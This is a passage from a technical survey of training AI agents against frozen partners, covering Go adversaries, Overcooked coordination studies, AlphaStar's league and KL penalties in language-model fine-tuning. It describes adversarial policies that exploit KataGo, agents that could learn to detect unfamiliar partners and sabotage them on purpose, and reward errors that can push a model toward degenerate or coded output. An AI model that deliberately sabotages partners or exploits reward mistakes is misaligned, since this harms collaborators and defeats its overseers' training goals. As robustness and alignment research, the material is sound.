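The benchmark alone would have made the role-playing user look better than it was, because it showed a small gain that did not appear in the study with people. The same caution applies to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which reports that an assistant improved on this kind of benchmark with every simulated user tried, whether that user was instructed or trained.

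The 2017 partner had also learned from human dialogue, so human data alone does not make a frozen partner safe to train against. One likely difference is that the negotiator was rewarded for gaining points at its partner's expense, which pushed it toward behavior that the human data hardly covered, while the assistant was rewarded for helping. Suh and colleagues note that the simulator must still remain realistic as the assistant changes during training. They suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly or limiting simulated conversations to a few turns that continue a real one.

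### Freezing one role

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes asymmetric self-play, in which a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The solver earns reward for succeeding, and the proposer earns it for setting tasks that the solver fails. Normally both learn, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

*Search Self-play* (2025) compared training only the proposer or only the solver with training both, and training both worked better. With a frozen proposer, the solver's reward quickly leveled off near 0.9 because it had mastered the kind of task that this proposer sets and was given nothing harder. When both learned, the solver's success rate dipped at times because the proposer had found harder tasks, but the solver ended up more capable on outside tests. A high score against a frozen partner can therefore mean that the learner has nothing left to learn from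 it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in safety training, where a model that learned to resist a fixed attacker did not generalize well to other tests.

Lessons learned against a fixed opponent can still be useful elsewhere. In *TextCraft* (2026), language models played a strategy game against one of four bots, or a mixture of them, and a separate model wrote a handbook of advice from the results. Each handbook contained a counter to its training opponent's armies. Only some of these counters worked against other opponents, but one simple plan, built around continuously producing a single type of unit, won 63 of 80 games against eight language models. The experiment had only one training run per condition, so it can't show how often training against a fixed opponent produces such general lessons.

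### Adversaries trained against a frozen Go program

A partner that imitates people has obvious gaps to exploit, but research on the board game Go shows that even much greater strength gives a partner little protection. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

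In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy's exploitability is how much more a best response to it earns than perfect play by both sides would give. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any policy that reliably beats a frozen program gives a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

In the researchers' victim-play method, the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random parameters, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

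The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped the attack completely by adding a rule that prevented KataGo from passing in such positions.

A second adversary, trained against the protected program, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the move before. This adversary won all 1,048 test games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes KataGo stronger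 than any human player. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary was not good at Go, and human amateurs beat it. A best response can defeat one very strong player and still lose to much weaker ones. In its original form, the adversary also transferred poorly to two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but the underlying weakness was more widespread. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

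Unlike a typical learner, these adversaries could consult the victim's network while planning and aimed only to beat it. The 2017 negotiator found its partner's weaknesses without access to the partner's predictions. Still, the Go result shows that ordinary play can leave serious weaknesses undiscovered, since enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years before this one came to light. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other in this card game differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them, though with only one such training run per agent.

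Cooperative policies can have similar weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied a fixed policy that had learned a cooperative game by self-play. The policy earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversary, even though the method discouraged the adversary from simply refusing to play. The policy relied on the two agents moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary broke that convention. An ordinary learner paired with this frozen policy would instead be rewarded for following the convention, so it would adopt the clockwise rule even if people had no such rule.

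### Can training remove the weaknesses?

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an updated KataGo. It learned a slightly different version of the same attack and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

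In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others on later versions of KataGo. One alternated training between KataGo and its adversaries for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against a frozen KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

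| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move by the program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 version | Program gives away two stones and then cannot recapture | 512 | 91% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
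| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the adversary had used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked, and the program played at a superhuman level even with the smaller search.

The nine-round contest also shows how narrowly a program can learn from a frozen opponent. After each round, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just faced, and with modest search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. The next adversary then won by changing details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the program's training on one did not carry over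 well to the next.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. However, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. The researchers recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, and also suggest methods that train against a whole population of strategies.

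## Can a stored population of partners do better than one?

A stored population of partners usually does better than one. In a cooperative cooking game, an agent trained with 96 frozen partners did better with people than an agent trained with one frozen imitation of a person. In competitive games, stored opponents keep a learner from forgetting how to beat strategies it has already faced. But a population prepares a learner for people only if some of its members play roughly like people, and adding members doesn't guarantee that.

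### Two methods with similar names

In population-based training, nothing is frozen. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune the settings of a training run, such as the size of each update. One version for reinforcement learning works like this:

1. Start 10 to 80 networks with different settings and train them in parallel.
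2. After every one to ten million steps of play, rank the networks by their average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, replace its parameters and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continue training.

On 15 levels of a 3D game, the best network averaged 106% of human performance with this method, compared with 93% when the same number of random settings were tried. With ten or fewer networks, results were often worse and less reliable, because the method is greedy and a small group soon loses too much variety.

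In a cooperative game, the networks trained with this method are also each other's partners, and copying pushes them toward a single convention. Suppose two of three agents in the signaling game use code A and the third uses code B, which disagrees with A in every state. Each A agent succeeds with one of its two partners and averages 0.5. The B agent averages 0, so the trainer overwrites it with a copy of an A agent, even if B was the human code. The group can then drift together, just as two copies can in self-play.

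Training against a stored population does freeze the partners. The best-known cooperative version is Fictitious Co-Play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, which determines each agent's starting parameters.
2. Save a frozen copy, or checkpoint, of each agent every 10 million steps for a billion steps.
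3. Keep three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained one, the one that earns closest to half the final reward, and the fully trained one.
4. Start a new agent, pair it with a random member of this pool of 96 in each episode, and update only the new agent.

The new agent learns a best response to the whole pool. With K frozen partners ρ₁ to ρ_K, it maximizes the average

(1/K) · Σ J(π, ρₖ).

The learner's network has a memory of the episode so far, so it can adjust to the partner it seems to have. The objective is an average over K partners, so a partner unlike all the others counts for only 1/K of it, and the learner can do badly with that partner with little effect on the average.

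### The pool has to contain the human code

Suppose a sender in the signaling game plays several rounds with the same frozen receiver and sees each guess. It can use the early rounds to learn the receiver's code and then score perfectly. With three states there are only six codes, so if each self-play run settles on a code at random, a pool of eight receivers includes the human code 77% of the time. With ten states there are 3,628,800 codes, and a pool of 32 receivers has about a 1 in 113,000 chance of including the human one.

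A sender trained with that pool learns to tell up to 32 codes apart, which doesn't help it communicate with a person who uses none of them. It might instead learn to work out any code from feedback. A larger and more varied pool makes that more likely, but the sender doesn't need this skill if recognizing the stored codes is enough to earn the reward.

Different seeds may not produce different conventions, since every run uses the same reward and learning algorithm. In the lever game described earlier, self-play pairs settle on one of the nine identical levers. If people choose the tenth because it stands out, no number of self-play runs will produce a partner that plays like them, and a best response to a pool of self-play partners will never pull the tenth lever either.

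### Cooking with people

Most experiments on this question use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks 20 points. In some kitchens the cooks block each other unless they walk around in the same direction, and in others one cook has to pass ingredients to the other.

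*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version and compared three agents. The first trained by self-play, and the second by population-based training in a group of three. The third trained with a frozen imitation policy, which had learned from about eight games between people in each kitchen. In most kitchens, the third agent began with self-play and moved gradually to the imitation policy, because agents that started with a competent partner let the partner do all the work.

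Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation policy scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage over both was statistically significant. That analysis excludes 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly tested the agent's reactions instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over population-based training was still significant, but the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

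The self-play agent and the agent from population-based training failed in similar ways. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, both agents usually kept to one direction and collided with the person until the person gave way. However, the population had three agents, which made this a weak test of population-based training, given what Jaderberg and colleagues had found about small populations.

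Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play against three alternatives: self-play, 32 agents that all learned together, and an agent trained with one frozen imitation policy. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of these agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). People also preferred it to the agent trained with the imitation policy, but that difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

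This is the most direct comparison of many frozen partners with one, but the single partner was at a disadvantage because it had learned from half of a dataset with only five human games per kitchen. A better imitation might have reduced the difference. Carroll and colleagues had suggested putting several human models in the pool, but the study did not include such a pool.

### Why earlier checkpoints help

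Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with different pools and counted the soups that each team delivered per game.

| Frozen partners in training | Tested with an imitation of people | Tested with new self-play agents of mixed skill | Tested with untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents at three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

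Variety in skill mattered more than the number of seeds. An agent trained with 12 frozen partners, from four seeds at three skill levels each, made 8.4 deliveries when playing with a model that imitates people, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 fully skilled partners. Using 32 seeds at all three skill levels raised the figure to 10.6, and 128 seeds raised it only to 10.8. Leaving out the earlier checkpoints also significantly reduced deliveries in games with people.

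A fully trained self-play partner nearly always does its share of the work on time. A learner that meets only such partners gets no practice with one that stands still, blocks the way or leaves a pot half full. People do all of these things, and Strouse and colleagues found that human players spent much of each game without moving. Untrained partners give the learner practice at working around someone and doing most of the job alone, while half-trained partners give it practice at filling gaps. When playing with people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent split its work almost evenly between two pots, as people did, using its more-used pot 55.5% of the time. The other agents used one pot much more than the other.

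Checkpoints also require no extra training, because training the finished agents produces them anyway. But they come from the same runs as the finished agents, so they probably add few new conventions. For example, if a finished agent walks clockwise, its earlier checkpoints may also walk clockwise, only less skillfully.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Several methods are meant to supply the missing conventions by changing how the partners are trained. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives partners a bonus for the entropy of the pool's average policy, meaning how evenly that policy spreads probability over the possible actions. The average is 50/50 if one partner always walks clockwise and another always walks counterclockwise, but it is also 50/50 if both choose at random, in which case the pool contains no conventions.

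*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead rewards each new partner for scoring badly with the earlier ones. On its own, this encourages sabotage, since an agent can learn to detect an unfamiliar partner and play badly on purpose. To prevent this, the method also trains each agent to play well with a copy of itself from positions that a mixed pair has reached, so that an unfamiliar position is no longer a useful signal for sabotage. In a test with people, the resulting agent was the only one to score above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045). The study also found that people followed several conventions and that the agent had learned more than one.

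Both methods still look for conventions among policies that do well at the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives partners preferences that the game doesn't reward, such as a 5-point bonus or penalty for picking up an onion. A partner with a bonus for the tenth lever would choose it, although one trained by ordinary self-play never would. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners, and can adjust it with a small amount of human data. This adjustment makes human conventions more likely to appear in the pool, but it requires human data, which Fictitious Co-Play doesn't need.

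Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how much the members of such pools differ. In each situation, they took the entropy of the pool's average policy and subtracted the average entropy of its members' policies. This gives ln 2 − 0 = 0.69 for the two partners that always walk in opposite directions, and 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for two that choose between those directions at random.

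Over five kitchens, pools of eight partners averaged 0.31 with Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 with the entropy bonus and 0.43 with the reward for failing together. But a pool can have a high average and still contain near-duplicates. In one kitchen, two partners in the pool trained with the entropy bonus differed by only 0.005.

Even a pool without duplicates may leave out human play. Training partners to differ works well when there are few possible conventions, such as two walking directions, but in the signaling game with ten states, 32 different codes cover fewer than one in 100,000 of the possibilities. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adding partner diversity often isn't enough for reliable play with strangers. Their method blocks certain situations during training so that the learner encounters a wider range of imperfect partner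 behavior.

### Past opponents in competitive games

The other player's mistakes help an agent in competition and hurt it in cooperation, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent aims for 8 points but gets only 1 if its partner makes a mistake. A competitive agent therefore doesn't need its opponents to share its conventions, and stored opponents serve a different purpose from stored partners.

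A stored population is meant to prevent forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest self learns to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again, without getting better. Fictitious self-play instead trains it against a mixture of all its past strategies. Suppose the store contains 50 copies that play rock, 30 that play paper and 20 that play scissors, and a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Against a random member, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The agent learns paper, and adding it to the store reduces the share of rock. As this continues, the store approaches an even mixture, which is an equilibrium because no strategy can beat it on average. Fictitious self-play converges to such an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

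In practice, a store of past selves can be a slow teacher. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. The company's solution was a league, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. It had 12 learning agents with three different jobs:

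- Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against stored players, and met a stored player more often if it beat them more often.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against all stored players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

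All 12 regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the store, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The trainers also periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses. An exploiter resembles the adversaries that researchers trained against KataGo and can be just as narrow. But once an exploiter's copy is in the store, the main agents keep playing against it until they can beat it.

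Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a simplified setting with one map and one faction. They rated agents on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of games. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
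| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half stored players | 1540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1693 | |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | |

An agent that trained only against an even mixture of its past selves reached a rating of just 1143. Adding stored players to self-play barely raised its rating but greatly reduced forgetting. Most of the gain in strength came from the exploiters.

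AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in anonymous online games. They could still have serious weaknesses that these games didn't reveal, because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't study it over repeated games. Their strength came from human data as well as the league. All the agents started from a policy trained to imitate human games and were penalized for departing from it, and without any human data the rating in the simplified setting was only 149.

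League training also did not make the agents play like people. One professional called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual". That doesn't matter in an opponent, but it could be a serious problem in a teammate.

Developers still combine different kinds of partners. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, trains against a league of its strongest versions, a set of deliberately flawed players, and a long history of frozen past versions. The past versions let it practice exploiting mistakes that its stronger opponents no longer make.

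### Which approach leads now?

The strongest recent result in tests with people in the cooking game comes from a stored population whose members have trained in many different kitchens. When AI agents from separate runs are paired, programs written by language models now lead in a harder version of the cooking game and in a card game that tests memory, but earlier methods still score higher in Hanabi. The study of these programs did not include games with people.

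Zhang and colleagues trained self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and froze six of them at three stages of training each. They then trained a new agent with these 18 partners, again in generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict how the kitchen would look after each step, which requires predicting the partner's move. Varying the kitchens discourages conventions that depend on one layout, an effect Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019.

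In the study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with agents from Fictitious Co-Play, the entropy bonus, the reward for failing together and two other methods. People also rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while most of its competitors had trained specifically in the one where they played. One competitor was a self-play agent that had also trained in generated kitchens, but without stored partners. In a simpler task with new partners in new surroundings, agents trained that way earned about half as much as agents trained with stored partners too.

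The new agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. The agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot when it had a skilled partner, who could then fill that pot, but with a less skilled partner it usually completed the upper pot so that at least one soup started cooking. Its pool of frozen partners was slightly less diverse than the others by the entropy measure (0.30), so entropy alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do with people.

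Different methods lead in other games. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested a method that predicts the partner's intention, using a cooking game where players can't see everything. In games with 66 people, this method scored higher than the 2024 method that generates partners, and people most often ranked it first. It has not been compared with the agent from Zhang and colleagues.

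Many studies still rely on simulated partners, which can be misleading. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, trains with 16 stored partners and tests with new ones made by the same procedure. If that procedure never produces the human code, both sets will lack it, and a high test score won't reveal the problem. Partners trained on human data don't fully solve this, because the 2023 study of biased partners found that imitation policies covered only part of the range of human play.

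In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would play well with independently created partners. The model had two hours to test and revise its program, using copies of the program as partners. It couldn't see programs from other runs, and the finished program played without further help from the model.

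On six kitchens from a harder version of the cooking game, programs from separate runs averaged between 120 and 218 points when paired with each other. Agents trained separately with Fictitious Co-Play averaged between 1 and 46. Those agents also did poorly with copies of themselves (22 to 95), so unfamiliar conventions do not fully explain their low scores. In Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 points with partners from other runs, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in an earlier study.

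The language models may coordinate well because they learned from much of the same human writing, which gives separate runs a common source of conventions. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens where its programs beat every earlier method, and the programs also worked well together in two newly designed kitchens. Claude Fable 5.1 tested its own program against alternative partners it had written, which resembles training with a population.

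Chirra and colleagues tested human conventions more directly in the card game Hanabi, where self-play agents from separate training runs often fail when paired with each other. They used bots trained on human games and one that follows written conventions popular among players. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

| Agent | With agents from other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
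|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, an earlier method | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play tied to a program by GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

These scores show that people don't all play by the same conventions. Off-belief learning did well with the bots trained on human games but very badly with the bot that follows written conventions. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 those conventions raised its program's score with the bot that uses them but slightly lowered it with the others. A pool that contains only one human convention may therefore still leave an agent unprepared to play with many people.

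The agent in the last row learned by self-play with a penalty for giving low probability to the action the program would choose. It did better with both kinds of bot than the program did alone, and when paired with agents from other runs, it almost matched the best earlier methods. Here a single fixed policy worked as an anchor without any stored partners, because it already contained conventions that people use and the learner could improve on its play.

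## How does a KL penalty to a reference model work?

The best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted copy of the frozen reference model, in which answers with higher rewards gain probability relative to those with lower rewards. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, which is how the penalty counters drift.

### Deriving the best policy

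For a given prompt, let ref(y) be the probability that the reference gives to answer y, π(y) the probability that the learner gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / ref(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is KL(learner to reference). To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp[r(y)/β] / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp[r(y)/β] over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

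r(y) = β · ln[π\*(y) / ref(y)] + β · ln Z.

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, ref(y) cancels and leaves

β · ln Z − β · KL(learner to π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the learner. The KL divergence in the second is zero when the learner equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, we multiply the probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e³ = 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives the new probabilities 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

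| Policy | First answer (reward 0) | Second answer (reward 1) | Third answer (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Best with β = 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Best with β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Best with β = 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.51 |

With β = 1, a learner that always gave the third answer would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6, for a total of −1.6. The best policy gets a reward of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.52.

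### What the solution allows

For any two answers a and b, the solution implies

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ref(a) / ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β].

If an English message and a coded message earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so English stays exactly as likely relative to code as it was in the reference model. Reward alone would not determine which one the model uses.

A large enough difference in reward can outweigh the reference model's preference for one answer over another. If the reference model gives one answer a billionth of the probability of another, the rarer answer becomes the more probable of the two once its reward is higher by more than 20.7β, because ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7. With β = 0.05, that is a difference of about 1 point. This holds even when the reward is mistaken, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty offers no protection when errors in the reward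 are occasionally enormous.

The solution rules out only answers with a reference probability of zero, since zero multiplied by any number is still zero. This rarely applies, because language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability. But the learner trains on answers it has sampled, and an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance may never come up. A real run can therefore stop well short of the solution, which describes where training would end if it ran perfectly.

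The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 4 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 4, so a β of 0.1 might restrain the policy tightly in one project and loosely in another.

### From melodies to language models

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the penalty to a network already trained on human data. Earlier methods in KL control, a branch of control theory, had penalized departures from the previous policy or from a uniform one. This first paper was about melodies and molecules, although Lambert associates the penalty's origin with dialogue agents. Some of the same researchers extended the method to dialogue in 2019.

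The researchers trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They froze one copy as the reference and trained another to follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. After the music theory training, that share fell to almost zero.

The researchers trained one network on the rules alone, with no tie to the reference. The original network would have given the notes it played a typical probability of 0.026, or about 1 in 38. There were 38 possible actions, so judged by the original network's probabilities, it was playing at random. All three versions of the researchers' method stayed closer to the original. Listeners also preferred these versions' melodies to the original network's, but they didn't hear the network trained without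 a reference, so this test can't show how much the tie contributed.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to large language models. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, and trained a separate reward model on people's choices among four texts. In one task, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. After it was trained with 5,000 human comparisons for each style, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one.

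The researchers had three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output and keeps the learner near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and used an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

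An accident during the project showed that the penalty controls little apart from language. A coding error made training seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, while the penalty continued to pull toward natural text. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it in response to every prompt. The output was coherent, whereas the researchers would have expected gibberish if the error had reversed only the reward.

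### Estimating the penalty from samples

Suppose the learner writes a three-word response, giving the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, while the reference gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, which add up to 1.79. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.82.

One response gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compared three formulas for calculating this estimate. In the formulas, u is the reference's probability for the sampled output divided by the learner's. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the learner answers "yes" half the time and the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.51 nats.

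| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln u | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | (ln u)² / 2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | u − 1 − ln u | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The first estimator is the difference in log-probabilities described earlier, which is correct on average but noisy. The second is never negative, but it is biased. The third adds u − 1 to the first. This term is 0.8 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no", and it averages to zero, so the third estimator is also correct on average. The added term offsets much of the variation and keeps every estimate from falling below zero.

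The differences between the estimators depend on how far apart the policies are. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was off by only 0.2% on average. When the true divergence was 0.5, k2 was off by 25% on average, and the standard deviation of k3 was 1.7 times the true value, only slightly better than 2 times for k1.

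### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct training signal. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces using its slope with respect to each parameter.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain why it matters whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss. Changing the learner's parameters affects the average penalty by changing both which responses the learner writes and the penalty estimated for each response. A penalty in the reward accounts only for the first effect, and a penalty in the loss only for the second.

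With k1, the second effect averages to zero because the learner's probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct signal on average. If k1 is in the loss instead, it adds noise without pulling the learner toward the reference, and a larger β only increases the noise.

The researchers trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on math problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable for Llama at every β they tried except 0.1, and for Qwen at two of the β values. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward.

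Training was stable with k3 in the loss, a placement popularized by GRPO, an algorithm for training language models to reason. However, this combination doesn't apply the reverse KL penalty that its users usually state in their objective. Averaging Shah and colleagues' formula for its signal over the possible next words gives the slope of the forward KL divergence at that point in the text. The slopes of the two divergences are nearly the same while the models are close and differ more as the models move apart. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, placements with a correct signal produced models that did better on math and on science questions outside the training data.

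Their study left out k2, or (ln u)²/2, which is a biased estimate but can work well in the loss because its slope, calculated for a whole response, is correct on average. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), k2 was the most stable of the three for language models that generate text by diffusion, while k3 produced occasional extreme spikes. The probability of a response is hard to calculate for these models, and the exponential in k3 magnifies any error in it.

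### Holding the distance instead of β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

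new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target KL is 6 nats and the learner's KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive writing. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

A fixed β and a fixed divergence target respond differently to large rewards. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the learner ends 0.30 nats from the reference. Multiplying all the rewards by 4 without changing β raises the third answer's probability from 12% to 99%. A controller holding the divergence at 0.30 nats would instead raise β to 4, keeping the probabilities at 41%, 47% and 12%. The controller limits how far large rewards can move the learner, but it doesn't control which answers change.

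According to Lambert, developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and one widely used training library has deleted its controller. Another library now applies the penalty in the loss, with a fixed β of 0.05.

### The reference as a prior

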